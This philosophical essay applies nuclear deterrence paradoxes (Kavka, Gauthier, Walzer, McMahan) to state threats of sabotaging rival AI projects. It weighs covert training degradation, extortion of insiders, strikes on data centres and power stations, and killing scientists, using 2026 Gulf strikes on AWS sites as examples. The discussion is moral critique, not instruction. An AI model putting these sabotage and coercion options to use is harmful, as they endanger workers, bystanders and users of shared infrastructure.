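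In *Gauthier on Deterrence* (1986), the philosopher Mark Vorobej imagines two rational countries, A and B. B would like to attack A if A would not retaliate. A most wants to avoid an attack, but if attacked it would rather not retaliate, because retaliating would leave it worse off. B knows all this. A can announce that it will retaliate, but B won't believe that a rational country would act against its own interests. If the best way for A to prevent an attack is to express a real intention to retaliate, it seems rational for A to intend to act irrationally.

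### When the intention pays

Suppose that the deterrer values peace at 1, an attack that she leaves unanswered at *u*, and an attack that she answers at 0, where *u* is somewhere between 0 and 1. These numbers measure only how well things go for her. Let the chance of an attack be *p* if she doesn't have the intention to retaliate and *q* if she does, and assume that she would carry the intention out. Without it, she can expect

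(1 − *p*) + *pu* = 1 − *p*(1 − *u*).

With it, she can expect 1 − *q*, because an attack would now leave her with nothing. So the intention pays when

*q* < *p*(1 − *u*).

If *p* is 0.5 and *u* is 0.4, she can expect 0.7 without the intention, so she does better with it if it brings the chance of attack below 0.3. If it lowers the chance to 0.2, she can expect 0.8. If it lowers the chance only to 0.4, she can expect 0.6, so she would do better without the intention even though it makes an attack less likely. The more bearable an unanswered attack would be, the more the intention has to reduce the chance of attack. If *u* were 0.9, it would have to bring that chance below 0.05. If *u* were 0, any reduction would be enough, but then retaliating would be no worse for her than not retaliating, so there would be no paradox.

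The inequality has the same form as the one for Kavka's revised third condition, but the probability called *q* there is called *p* here. Kavka counts the harm to everyone, while a selfish deterrer counts only her own losses.

Gauthier held that forming the intention is rational if it gives the deterrer the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The scale from 0 to 1 is only a convenience. If someone gives the three outcomes utilities of *a*, *b* and *c*, from best to worst, then *u* is (*b* − *c*)/(*a* − *c*), and the inequality stays the same.

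### Whether a rational intention makes the act rational

In a 1984 article Gauthier concluded that if it is rational to form the intention to retaliate, it is also rational to retaliate. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, sets out Gauthier's reasoning as follows. Nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational. But it is rational for the deterrer to intend to retaliate, because having this intention is the best way to get what she wants. So it must be rational to retaliate. If it weren't, she could never make a threat that anyone believed, and so could never benefit from deterrence.

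MacIntosh first objects that this sounds like arguing that something is true because it would be useful if it were. But he sees a possible reply, that rationality, unlike truth, may depend on what is advantageous. Gauthier's "straightforward maximizer" always does whatever will serve her best from then on, so nobody believes her threats to do things that would hurt her. She would do better to become someone who adopts the most advantageous policy and sticks to it. Such a person retaliates because her policy requires it, and Gauthier thinks it is inconsistent to approve of the policy while condemning the act.

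As with Kavka's paradox, the conflict is between three claims:

- It is rational to form the intention to retaliate.
- It would be irrational to retaliate.
- If it is rational to form an intention, it is rational to carry it out when the expected occasion arises.

Gauthier denies that retaliating would be irrational. Lewis denies the third claim, which links the rationality of the intention to that of the act, because he judges the two separately. He adds that his position is consistent even if an irrational act is, as Gauthier uses the term, one that nobody should perform. Kavka agrees with Lewis about the link, but thinks a fully rational person can't form the intention directly.

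Vorobej accepts the link and uses it against Gauthier. By Gauthier's standard, an act is rational if it comes from the most advantageous disposition. Before an attack, that is the disposition to retaliate, which is worth 0.8 with the numbers above and *q* at 0.2, compared with 0.7 for the disposition to hold back. After an attack, retaliating is worth 0 and holding back is worth 0.4, so the same standard now favours holding back. If retaliation would then be irrational, and nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, it was never rational to intend to retaliate.

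Gauthier's answer was that the deterrer allowed for the possibility of failure when she chose her policy, and would be counting it twice if she chose again. MacIntosh disagrees, because her situation has changed. When she chose the policy, it might still have prevented an attack, but now it can only cause more harm. Gauthier could say that the best kind of person to be is one who doesn't reconsider. But if she is able to reconsider, his standard implies that she should. If she isn't, she has something like a doomsday machine in her head, and it's hard to see how she is choosing to retaliate, whereas Gauthier wanted her retaliation to be a free and rational choice.

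The game theorists Brams and Kilgour similarly objected that Gauthier's calculation is sensible only if a prior commitment guarantees that the deterrer will carry out her threat. This also affects the inequality, because if the rival expects her to reconsider, *q* will be no lower than *p* and she will gain nothing by forming the intention.

### Changing one's preferences

MacIntosh thinks that Gauthier's argument fails, but that it is still rational both to intend to retaliate and to do it. He says that Gauthier and his critics wrongly assumed that the deterrer's preferences stay fixed. If wanting something else would make her more likely to get what she now wants, it is rational for her preferences to change. A leader who wants to prevent a war should therefore come to prefer retaliating if attacked. She can then intend to retaliate in the ordinary way, and if she does retaliate, she will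 be doing what she prefers.

This avoids Vorobej's objection. After an attack, the leader would have no reason to change back, because retaliating would be best by her new preferences. It also preserves the usual view that a rational act is the one that best serves a person's preferences.

Lewis had considered a similar idea in a footnote to *Devil's bargains and the real world*. He thinks that if someone implants in herself a desire to retaliate that doesn't fit with her other desires, acting on it is rational only in the minimal sense that it satisfies that one desire, not her desires taken as a whole. MacIntosh could reply that she should change her other desires as well. But someone who cares more about revenge than about her country's survival has less reason to avoid a war, so a leader who changed that much might be worse at preventing one. She would also have corrupted her preferences,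 as Kavka's good leader corrupts her character.

### Anger at an imagined attack

Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, accepts most of Kavka's argument but thinks a fully rational person can intend to retaliate. He says Kavka's reasoning leaves out her emotions. When she imagines the attack happening despite everything she did to prevent it, she becomes angry enough to want revenge, and in that state she decides to retaliate. She knows retaliating would be irrational, but she is only imagining the attack, and deciding this way benefits her. Her opponents know that people react like this, so they are deterred.

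Kroon argues that someone can be fully rational even if she would stop being rational if her country were destroyed, just as a glass is fragile even if a physicist can describe strange conditions in which it wouldn't break. He also imagines a woman, Smith, who would become psychotic if a certain thing happened to her, with disastrous results for whoever caused it. Smith refuses treatment because her condition deters people, and this seems perfectly sensible of her.

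Smith only predicts what she would do while psychotic, though, and doesn't intend it. Kroon thinks the angry leader is different, because her decision comes from things she cares about now, such as her country. This does make it more like an intention. But he admits that if she were still truly rational after a real attack, she would not retaliate. So she has to think something like "I will retaliate, unless I keep my head". That may be an awareness that she might lose control of herself rather than an intention to retaliate.

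His account also works less well for threats made to protect allies. Kroon notes that people may feel much less vengeful about an attack on a friend than about an attack on themselves, and he thinks this was always the problem with the American promise to protect Western Europe with nuclear weapons.

### What Gauthier withdrew in 1994

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, gave up his earlier defence of deterrence but kept the idea that it can be rational to honour a commitment when breaking it would be better for you. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, explains that this idea mattered to Gauthier because he wanted to show that rational people must act morally, even when they know that it will be worse for them (Parfit thought he had failed). For that purpose, keeping one's word matters more than carrying out threats.

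Gauthier's example of keeping one's word is about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and the other's a week later. Both would do better by harvesting together. But the first farmer is about to retire to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, he gains nothing by returning the help. If he at each point does whatever is best for him from then on, his neighbour will see this and refuse to help. If he can sincerely promise to return the help and keeps his word, he does better than if he had harvested alone. Gauthier concludes that it is rational to return the help.

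He draws the same conclusion about Kavka's "toxin puzzle". A rich man offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, he believes that you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. He is very good at judging intentions, and he will pay before you drink. Kavka thought that drinking would be irrational once the money was in the bank, and that this makes the intention hard to form. Gauthier thinks it is rational to drink, because people who would drink get a million dollars for a day's illness, while the others get nothing.

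In both cases, keeping the commitment leaves the person better off than if he had never made it. For Gauthier, this is the test of whether it is rational to keep a commitment one would now prefer to break. A threat usually fails the test. Suppose two neighbours maintain a lane together, and one threatens to stop if the other does. She would rather maintain it alone than let it fall into disrepair, but she hopes the threat will keep him working. If he stops anyway and she carries out her threat, she has no usable lane. If she had never made the threat, she would have maintained the lane alone, which she prefers. So carrying out the threat is irrational, and since she knows this, she can't sincerely make it.

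In the notation above, *p* is 1, because the neighbour was certain to stop if she didn't threaten him, so the threat was a good gamble if its chance of success, 1 − *q*, was greater than *u*. Gauthier now says that this isn't enough. The farmer who promises help makes his sacrifice after his promise has worked, whereas the woman who makes a threat makes hers after it has failed.

The test has a drawback, which Gauthier illustrates with another harvest example. Suppose returning the help has an 80 per cent chance of leaving the first farmer with 8 and a 20 per cent chance of leaving him with 0, while harvesting alone would give him 5. Promising to return the help is worth 6.4 on average, so he should want to promise it. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise will leave him worse off than if he had never made it, and by Gauthier's test he shouldn't keep it. His neighbour would get 9 by working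 alone but can expect only 8 from a promise that holds four times out of five, so he refuses to help and they both lose out.

Gauthier could have avoided this by returning to his 1984 view that people should keep any commitment it was reasonable to make. He refused because when a threat fails, the person who made it learns that making it did her no good. If she carries it out anyway, she ignores what she has learned.

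Gerald Dworkin had already rejected this kind of reasoning in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), arguing that a threat's failure can't by itself be a reason to reconsider whether making the threat was rational, since failure was always possible. He seems right about that, because a good bet is still a good bet if it loses. But someone who loses a bet has to pay the winner, while a deterrer whose threat fails owes nothing to anyone. Having made a good bet doesn't give her a reason to hurt herself further.

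Gauthier does allow that carrying out a failed threat can be rational when the threat belongs to a general policy. For example, a company might have a policy of starting a price war whenever a competitor undercuts it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this policy has deterred nine competitors, saving the company 10 each time, and that a price war with a tenth would cost it 40. Fighting would still leave the company 50 better off than if it had never had the policy.

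Gauthier withdrew his defence of "apocalyptic" threats, which would require the person making them to bring utter disaster on herself if they failed. The disaster would outweigh everything she had gained, or could hope to gain, from her policy of making threats, so she would be worse off than if she had never had the policy. Carrying out the threat would therefore be irrational. A rational person knows this in advance, so she can't sincerely make such a threat. Gauthier admits that she might then suffer a serious misfortune that the threat would have prevented. He thinks no theory of rationality can guarantee that her choices will look best both before and after she learns how things turned out.

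Whether a nuclear threat is apocalyptic depends on what it has achieved. If a country's threats had kept the peace for forty years, it might have gained more from them than it would lose by answering an attack with a single limited strike. Gauthier's argument is much stronger against all-out retaliation, which could cost the country everything that had survived the attack.

MacIntosh has since compared the two theories in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, using Gauthier's own standard that the correct theory of rationality is the one that would best advance people's aims if they followed it. He finds problems with both theories and proposes another.

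### Dworkin on legitimate threats

Dworkin sides with Kavka and Lewis about rationality. He thinks a person who carries out a failed threat may not be irrational, since she is acting on a commitment that was rational to make. But he thinks the act itself is irrational, because she has reasons against it and none for it. He is closer to Gauthier's 1984 view about morality, since he thinks someone entitled to make a threat needs no separate moral justification for carrying it out.

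Dworkin's example is a fund for the victims of road accidents. Normally it would be wrong to take money from a drunk driver to pay for an accident he didn't cause. But suppose the government announces that anyone caught driving drunk will have to pay into the fund. Dworkin thinks it may then collect the money, because the driver could have avoided paying by staying sober, had no right to drive drunk, and knew about the policy. These facts justify both the announcement and the fine. He adds that being entitled to do something doesn't necessarily give anyone a reason to do it, so he can hold that carrying out a threat is sometimes both permissible and irrational.

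On this view, a government may threaten an aggressor with roughly as much force as it could use to stop the aggression. It may not threaten people in the aggressor's cities, because they aren't attacking and so can't avoid the harm by refraining from attack. Dworkin thinks bombing them is wrong because threatening them is wrong, rather than the reverse.

The fund is an easier case than most deterrence because the fine pays for someone's medical treatment. A deterrer whose threat has failed may have to justify a harm that does no one any good, and it is much less clear that having given fair warning is enough to justify that.

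### Wrong acts and acts against one's interest

Kavka's paradox requires an act that would be wrong, while Gauthier's requires one that would be against the deterrer's interest. They are easy to confuse because all-out nuclear retaliation would probably be both. Lewis points out in *Devil's bargains and the real world* that the two paradoxes coincide if the deterrer's aims are good and urgent enough that it would be wrong to pursue them irrationally. MacIntosh describes such a deterrer, who wants only to minimise harm to everyone.

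But an act can be wrong without being against the deterrer's interest. Suppose a country could safely destroy an attacker's cities in retaliation, and would benefit from having one less rival. Massacring the inhabitants would still be wrong, so Kavka's paradox could arise. Gauthier's couldn't, because the rival would have every reason to believe the threat. By contrast, if the woman stops maintaining the lane after her neighbour stops helping, she harms herself but does him no obvious wrong.

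The same is true of a threat to disable a rival's AI project. If it would be right to disable the project, the threat doesn't raise Kavka's paradox. It could still raise Gauthier's if the rival would retaliate so heavily that attacking would be a bad idea for the state making the threat. The rival might then ignore the threat, as B ignored A's, even if there were a strong moral case for carrying it out.

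## The argument that the paradox disappears, and whom sabotage would harm

To show that a threat against an AI project escapes Kavka's paradox, a defender of such threats has to show that sabotage would be right. The argument might go like this:

1. A deterrent intention is wrongful only if the intended act would be wrong.
2. Sabotaging an AI facility does not attack innocent people.
3. Sabotage prevents the harm that the deterrer fears instead of avenging it, and such force is permissible.
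4. The threat commits the deterrer to nothing more than the sabotage.

So the intention to sabotage a rival's AI project, formed in order to deter it, is not wrongful.

This reply to Kavka is a reconstruction from the main features of the scheme that *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes.

The argument relies on the claim that an intention is innocent whenever the act would be permissible. This resembles Kavka's Wrongful Intentions Principle, on which an intention is wrong whenever the act would be wrong, but someone could accept that principle without accepting the claim. The claim is natural enough, though. If a shopkeeper may prosecute thieves, it seems that she may also intend to.

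The claims about innocent people and about prevention are meant to show that sabotage would be permissible. The final premise is that the deterrer threatens nothing worse than sabotage. One can doubt that a state may use force long before any harm occurs, and that a threat against a nuclear power would be limited to a data centre. But it helps to see first what would follow if the whole argument worked.

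### What happens to Kavka's conditions

In a Special Deterrent Situation, a defender can probably prevent a terrible offence only by intending to harm innocent people, although it would be wrong to harm them if deterrence failed. If the argument above is sound, the deterrer is no longer in such a situation. She need not intend any harm to innocent people, because sabotage damages machines. She also has no conclusive moral reason to hold back if the rival ignores her, since that is when sabotage would do some good.

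Kavka's 1978 definition also requires that the sanction do very great harm, and sabotage does not meet this condition either. A rival's superintelligence might be a catastrophe, but losing a data centre is an expensive setback. The smaller harm helps the deterrer, because a threat of sabotage meets the 1987 version of the condition, which depends on expected consequences, more easily than a nuclear threat does.

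The earlier inequality shows how much more comfortably. With *q* and *r* as the chances of the offence without and with the threat, *A* as the harm that the offence can be expected to do and *R* as the harm of carrying out the threat, the intention to retaliate reduces expected harm only if *r*(*A* + *R*) < *qA*. But sabotage may also prevent *A*. If it succeeds with probability *e*, the intention reduces expected harm when

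*r*((1 − *e*)*A* + *R*) < *qA*.

Suppose that sabotage works half the time and does a hundredth of the harm that the project would do. The left-hand side is then 0.51*rA*, so the intention reduces expected harm even if the threat deters nobody and *r* equals *q*. With nuclear retaliation as harmful as the attack, the threat had to cut the chance of an attack by more than half. (The comparison is with a government that neither threatens nor acts.)

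The remaining condition, that the intention would very likely deter the offence, is a factual question that the argument does not address. Rivals might ignore the threat, which would be a reason to think it useless but would not bring back the paradox.

All three of Kavka's paradoxes depend on the defender having conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat. If she has none, she isn't intending a wrong act. Her virtue doesn't stop her from forming the intention, because she can see that she would have good reason to act on it. She also doesn't need to corrupt herself or put a vengeful officer in charge, because a conscientious officer would be willing to do what she threatens.

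This would not refute Kavka, who says only that his paradoxes arise in some situations. The argument shows at most that deterring an AI project is not one of them. Kavka also mentions a case, which he owes to the philosopher Donald Regan, that raises the paradox about self-corruption without involving retaliation, so facts about data centres do not affect it. In that case, a villain credibly threatens to kill a great many hostages unless a certain good man corrupts himself.

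The paradox can also arise when no innocent people would be harmed. Suppose a government intends to execute every engineer who knowingly works on a rival's project, and all of them are guilty of something. Executing them would still be wildly excessive, so the intention might still be useful to have but wrong to act on. Kavka lists three reasons why retaliation might be wrong: the wrongdoer could be insane, the retaliation could be out of proportion to the offence, or it could seriously harm other people. Showing that sabotage spares the innocent deals only with the third.

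### Separating the target from the timing

A threat against an AI project differs from a nuclear threat in what it would destroy and when. To see how much each difference contributes, suppose a state has warned a rival not to build a dangerous AI system, and the rival has ignored the warning. In the revenge cases, the rival has already finished the system and used it to do terrible harm, and a strike could no longer reach anything the system depends on. In the prevention cases, the system is unfinished and a strike might end the project. For now, assume that the data centre has nobody in it and serves only the project.

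| | In revenge | To stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing a city | Kills innocent people and saves nobody | Kills innocent people and may save others |
| Wrecking a data centre | Destroys equipment and saves nobody | Destroys equipment and may save others |

Bombing a city in revenge is essentially the nuclear case, and all of Kavka's reasons against retaliating apply to it.

There is some case for the bombing if it would stop the project. Suppose that a government would give up its project only if it lost a city, that the project has a 10 per cent chance of killing 100 million people, and that bombing the city has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it. The bombing would then save 5 million lives on average, and might kill 200,000 people. It would pass the test of proportionality as McMahan states it, which is that the good an act aims at must outweigh the bad consequences, allowing for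 their probabilities.

But McMahan gives a second criterion, discrimination, which forbids intentionally killing noncombatants. The bombing fails this test because it works by killing people who threaten nobody. Someone who thinks a large enough catastrophe justifies an exception might accept the bombing anyway, and would then face no paradox. Anyone who thinks it would still be wrong still faces Kavka's problem, because the intention might save millions of lives even though carrying it out would be wrong. So showing that a threatened act would come in time to prevent the harm isn't enough to remove the paradox.

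Wrecking an empty data centre in revenge is much less terrible, but it destroys something valuable and protects no one. The state might hope to discourage other countries, or think that the rival deserves the loss, and these could be reasons enough. If they aren't, a small version of the paradox remains, in which it is right to intend a rather spiteful act to prevent a disaster. Few people would be troubled by that, and parents do something similar when they threaten to cancel a holiday the whole family is looking forward to.

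The difference in timing also affects whether blame matters, as Kavka's example of an insane wrongdoer shows. Punishing a madman for attacking someone would be wrong because he isn't to blame, but stopping him would not be. Revenge on a government that sincerely believed its AI system was safe would be unfair in much the same way, whereas a state that wanted only to stop the project would not have to show that anyone was wicked.

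The argument relies on the case in which a saboteur wrecks the data centre to stop the project. Acting while the project can still be stopped gives the saboteur a reason for the attack, and the choice of target limits the harm that this reason has to outweigh. Both the timing and the target matter more when there are people in the building. A strike that killed six technicians on the night shift would prevent nothing if it were done in revenge. If it were done to stop the project, it might be like other dangerous acts that people sometimes have to do to avert something worse, depending on who the technicians are and whether there was another way.

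### Ramsey's proposal to threaten only military targets

In essays collected in *The Just War* (1968), the Princeton theologian Paul Ramsey had already argued that choosing better targets could make nuclear deterrence morally acceptable. He accepted that even a conditional intention to kill innocent people is wrong. He compared threatening a rival's cities to tying babies to the front bumpers of cars, which would make drivers much more careful but would be wrong however many accidents it prevented.

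Ramsey thought that a government could deter its rival without intending a massacre by aiming only at military forces. Many missile bases, airfields and ports are near towns, and fallout travels, so a large nuclear war against military targets alone would still kill huge numbers of civilians. Each side would know this and would be afraid to start such a war. The government would foresee the civilian deaths but would not intend them.

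He was relying on the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes allows a person to cause harm that they foresee but do not intend. On the usual account, the act must not be wrong in itself, the person must aim only at the good effect, the harm must not be the means of producing it, and the good must be important enough to make up for the harm. The standard example is a pilot who bombs a weapons factory knowing that the blast will kill some people who live next door. If he would be just as satisfied if they were away, their deaths are not part of his plan.

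Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, objected in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that Ramsey's strategy depends on the civilian deaths. If attacks on military forces killed few civilians, they would not be frightening enough to deter anyone. Walzer thought a planner who needs these deaths for deterrence can't dismiss them as a side effect. He did not conclude that states must disarm at once, because he thought they had no safe alternative. He wrote that they "threaten evil in order not to do it". McMahan finds this puzzling, since a state that gave up its nuclear weapons would be unable to do the evil.

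McMahan says there is no generally accepted test for which consequences a person intends. He mentions a dispute about using small nuclear weapons on a European battlefield, where many civilians would die. A British church study, *The Church and the Bomb* (1982), held that a commander who chooses such a weapon is aiming at those deaths. Others disagree, arguing that the army would achieve its aims just as well if no civilians were there.

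The miracle test helps to explain what is wrong with Ramsey's proposal. It suggests that the deaths from a strike on a missile base would be a side effect, because the strike would destroy the missiles just as well if the nearby town were empty. But the threat of such a strike would lose the feature that was supposed to make it work if everybody knew that the towns were empty. So even if Ramsey is right that the deaths would be a side effect of the strike, Walzer is right that the threat depends on them.

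A threat to wreck a data centre does better, since it would work just as well if everyone had left the building and the surrounding area. In this respect it is closer to the threat of a limited nuclear strike on a remote military installation, which McMahan treats more leniently and thinks might satisfy both of his criteria.

But the reply works only as long as the deterrer relies on the loss of the project. The escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* includes attacks on the power plants that supply data centres. Suppose a planner can disable a data centre by destroying either the substation that feeds it or a power plant that also supplies a city. If he chooses the plant because the rival's government will be more afraid of a blackout, he is using civilians in the way Walzer objected to, and he can't defend himself by saying that he was only after the data centre.

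A policy can be wrong because it would kill too many people, even if nobody means to kill them. The American Catholic bishops held that even an honest effort not to strike civilians directly would not make a nuclear policy moral, because the planned strikes would do too much harm.

### Whether the people at the facility are liable

Even a data centre in a desert has engineers, guards, electricians and cleaners working in it. Killing them may not wrong them if they are liable to attack, meaning that they have lost, through their own conduct, the right not to be harmed in this way. Otherwise, their deaths count against the strike just as the deaths of passers-by would.

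Walzer thinks an army may attack munitions workers while they are at work in the factory, because they are helping soldiers to fight, but may not attack people who make the soldiers' food, since soldiers would need to eat anyway. An engineer who is training an AI system to plan attacks looks like the munitions worker, while one who is training a system to answer customers' questions looks more like the food worker. It is often hard to know which kind of engineer someone is, perhaps even for the engineer, because developers train general systems that can do many different things. Walzer is also discussing countries that are already at war, whereas the engineer may be working in peacetime on something that has harmed nobody so far.

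McMahan later argued, in *Killing in War* (2009), that people become liable to attack by being morally responsible for an unjust threat, whether or not they are soldiers. On this view, some people outside an AI facility would be more liable than those inside it. McMahan gives the example of United Fruit Company executives who helped persuade the Eisenhower administration to bring down Guatemala's government in 1954. Though civilians, they seem more responsible for what happened than the soldiers who took part. Similarly, a chief executive who understood the dangers of superintelligence and still urged his government to race for it would be far more responsible than a night guard, though the guard is much more likely to be at the facility when a missile hits.

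People can also be liable to one sort of harm but not another. A technician who helps run a reckless project can hardly complain if a saboteur wrecks the machine he operates and he loses his job, but he can complain if the saboteur kills him. He is one of perhaps thousands of people working on a project that may never do any harm, and he may have had good reason to believe his employer's assurances that it was safe. Even if he were liable to be killed when nothing else would stop the project, he could object to being killed if the saboteur could have struck when the building was empty or corrupted the software instead.

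Guards are a harder case because they may shoot at saboteurs. If it is right to disable the project, a guard who shoots endangers someone who is acting rightly, and the saboteur might be allowed to shoot back. But the guard probably thinks he is dealing with thieves or terrorists, and most people would not blame him for doing his job. It seems fairest to say that the saboteur may defend herself but should do a great deal to avoid him.

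Another way to attack the project is to target the people who know how to do it. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a model, by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory, of how two countries might compete over AI. In the model, a skilled workforce is one of the resources that each side could try to degrade in the other, along with chips, electricity, water and data. A country could do this harmlessly, for example by offering the scientists better jobs, or it could kill them. If scientists die in a strike on a cooling system, their deaths could be a side effect, because the strike would stop the project just as well if they were all away. But someone who shoots the scientists to get rid of their knowledge uses their deaths as the means, so the doctrine of double effect does not excuse the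 killing. The killer would have to show that each of them was liable to be killed.

Sabotage can wrong people without hurting them physically. Hendrycks and colleagues' discussion of covert methods includes "well-placed or extorted insiders" who could tamper with training data or the finished system. Suppose an intelligence service learns that an engineer has large gambling debts and threatens to expose him unless he ruins a training run. The service has coerced someone who may not be liable to any harm, and he may go to prison for the sabotage, even though no one dies and this looks like the mildest way to disable a project. So even the quieter steps on the escalation ladder can involve an attack on an innocent person.

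### People who use the same data centre

The most clearly innocent people are those who merely use the building. A hospital may keep its records in the same data centre where a company is training a dangerous AI system. The hospital has no control over the training and probably doesn't know about it.

Attacks in the Gulf give some idea of what can happen to users. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. An explosion damaged a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* listed disruptions at the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, two payments firms, and several big Emirati banks, including Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank.

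AWS divides each region into separate zones with their own power and cooling, so that the region can keep running if an accident takes out one zone. But the drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE region. In Bahrain, a second zone went down in April and the whole region went offline. On 15 September, AWS admitted that it could not recover data that customers had kept only in the Bahrain region, or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). It added that most customers had already moved elsewhere, many of them using backups.

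Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks, not trying to stop an AI project. Its Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it did work for the US military, and AWS declined to comment on that claim. An American air force contractor told reporters that only facilities inside the United States hold the more sensitive government work, although some contractors' data might have been affected. The strikes are therefore weak evidence about whether sabotage would work as a way of controlling AI, but better evidence about what happens to other people when someone wrecks a shared data centre for any reason.

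Fewer banks would depend on a site that a company used only to train its most advanced systems. Even so, the losses in the Gulf show a limit to the advice about building in remote places. Distance protects people from explosions, but it doesn't protect a customer whose payments pass through the building from hundreds of miles away. Hendrycks and colleagues separately suggest that governments use inspections and other forms of openness to tell dangerous projects from ordinary services. They hope this will reduce the risk of attacks on data centres that only run services for consumers. It would help less where the same building does both, and a government that wanted to protect its project would have an incentive to combine them.

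Electricity raises the same problem. Help Net Security reports an estimate that a very large site in Indiana that Amazon operates for the AI company Anthropic draws about 751 megawatts. If a power station that supplies such a site also supplies homes, a strike on the station would cut off both. People can go a month without a chatbot more easily than without heating or clean water.

### What a saboteur owes to bystanders

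Double effect doesn't forbid every strike that would harm users. If the saboteur wants only to end the project, and would be glad if the banks and hospitals carried on as normal, the harm to their customers is a side effect, and the question is whether it is too great. Suppose a strike would interrupt services for 10 million people, and 100 of them, or one in every 100,000, would die as a result, perhaps because an ambulance went to the wrong address. If the project had a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people, and the strike had an even chance of stopping it, the strike would save 5,000 lives on average. If the project's chance of killing a million people were only 1 in 100,000, the strike would save 5. So whether the harm to users is excessive depends on how dangerous the project really was.

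It also matters whether the users would benefit. They might if the danger is loss of control, but not if it is dominance by their own government. A fire crew can break down your door to stop a fire that would have reached your bedroom, and you would probably thank them later. People who lose their bank records only to protect foreigners might reasonably resent it, even if the strike was justified.

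Walzer thought the traditional doctrine of double effect was too easy to satisfy. He added that a soldier must do more than prefer that civilians not get hurt. He must try to reduce the harm to them and accept some risk or hardship in doing so. For a saboteur, this would mean choosing the method that interferes least with anything except the project, even if it is slower or riskier for those who carry it out. Stopping the training run would be better than wrecking the building, and wrecking the building would be better than bombing the power station. It would also mean warning customers in time for them to move their data. In the Gulf, the customers who lost everything were those with nothing stored elsewhere, which suggests that a warning could prevent a great deal of the harm. Afterwards, the saboteur's government would have a good reason to pay for the damage it had caused.

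The covert methods that Hendrycks and colleagues describe include degrading a system during training so that its performance is "lackluster" when it is finished. The saboteur can't warn anyone about the fault without giving up secrecy, even though this seems the gentlest way to stop a dangerous project because it causes no fire, blackout or loss of data. If the company doesn't notice the fault and sells the system, people may rely on it to check a prescription or design a bridge. To protect them, the saboteur would have to break the system so badly that nobody would want to use it, and then the company would be more likely to find out what had happened.

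### Iran's threats against Stargate

A threat can be inhumane even when its target is a data centre. On 3 April 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video about Stargate UAE, an AI data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners. A spokesman said Iran would respond if the United States attacked Iranian power plants. IBTimes UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) quotes him promising "complete and utter annihilation" of Israeli power and communications systems, and of similar companies in the region with American shareholders. Help Net Security reports that Iran had also named technology firms including Microsoft, Google and Apple as possible military targets, and that it did not carry out its threat against Stargate.

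In November Iran renewed the threat in broader terms. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, said Iran would strike the AI data centres that American companies are building in the region if President Trump restarted the war. According to CNN's *Iran’s top security official vows to inflict ‘economic crisis’*, he predicted a worse crash than 1929's and said there would "not be a single family in America" whose wealth escaped it. Stephen N R (2026), in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare*, pointed out that Rezaei gave no evidence that Iran could do so much damage, and that much of the AI industry is outside the Gulf.

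This is deterrence by punishment. Iran is threatening something that Americans value in order to influence a decision about something else, as the nuclear powers did with each other's cities. It has not said that it objects to the AI systems that Stargate will train. The threat resembles the case of wrecking a data centre in revenge, except that Rezaei is counting on the harm to bystanders, since his threat would be pointless if American families did not feel the loss. Walzer's objection to Ramsey applies unchanged, even though carrying out the threat would destroy only buildings and equipment.

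Governments that receive such threats may respond in ways that make less harmful forms of sabotage more difficult. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, cites a Reuters report, based on six unnamed sources, that the Emirates are redesigning Stargate. The new design would replace a single ten-square-mile campus, beside an air base that American aircraft use, with a network of smaller sites around the country. Possible protections include underground halls, blast-resistant concrete and air defences. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new design.

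Hendrycks and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite of this, with remote sites and an understanding that nobody will fortify them. A state trying to disable a project spread across a whole country would have to attack in many places, probably with heavier weapons, and some of those places might be close to people's homes. Even if it had no wish to hurt anyone, it would expect to hurt more people, and a strike proportionate against one isolated building might not be proportionate against twenty.

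### A weaker premise about innocent people

The premise that sabotage does not attack innocent people is false for some kinds of sabotage, such as extorting an engineer or bombing a power station to frighten a city. The defender could replace it with the weaker claim that a state can sometimes sabotage an AI project without aiming at innocent people or harming them out of proportion to the danger. This is much easier to believe, and if the rest of the argument works, it is enough to show that some threats of sabotage are not wrongful.

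But the weaker claim has to be checked separately for each method and each site. Suppose a government threatens to destroy a power station if its rival continues with an AI project, then discovers that the station also supplies three hospitals. If too many patients would die, the government has a conclusive moral reason not to carry out the threat. It may also believe that only a sincere threat will stop the rival. The threat would then raise Kavka's paradox again, even though the government never wanted to harm any patients.

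## Whether force may be used before the danger is imminent

Unlike nuclear retaliation, a strike on a data centre may prevent harm. But many attacks would prevent some harm and still be wrong. A government that bombed every foreign factory able to make weapons would probably prevent a few wars, and its neighbours would rightly call it an aggressor. So a defender of threats against AI projects has to show that a state may use force against this danger, perhaps years before it would harm anyone.

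### Pre-emptive and preventive force

Pre-emptive force is used against an attack that is about to begin, and preventive force against a danger that is expected but not yet imminent. In *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence?*, Gildea's interview with the Oxford philosopher David Rodin, Rodin compares pre-emption to stopping a fist that is already raised. His example is Israel's first strike in the Six-Day War of 1967, when there was good intelligence that its Arab neighbours were about to attack. His example of prevention is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq had not attacked the United States, but the American government believed that Iraq had or was developing weapons of mass destruction and would eventually use them.

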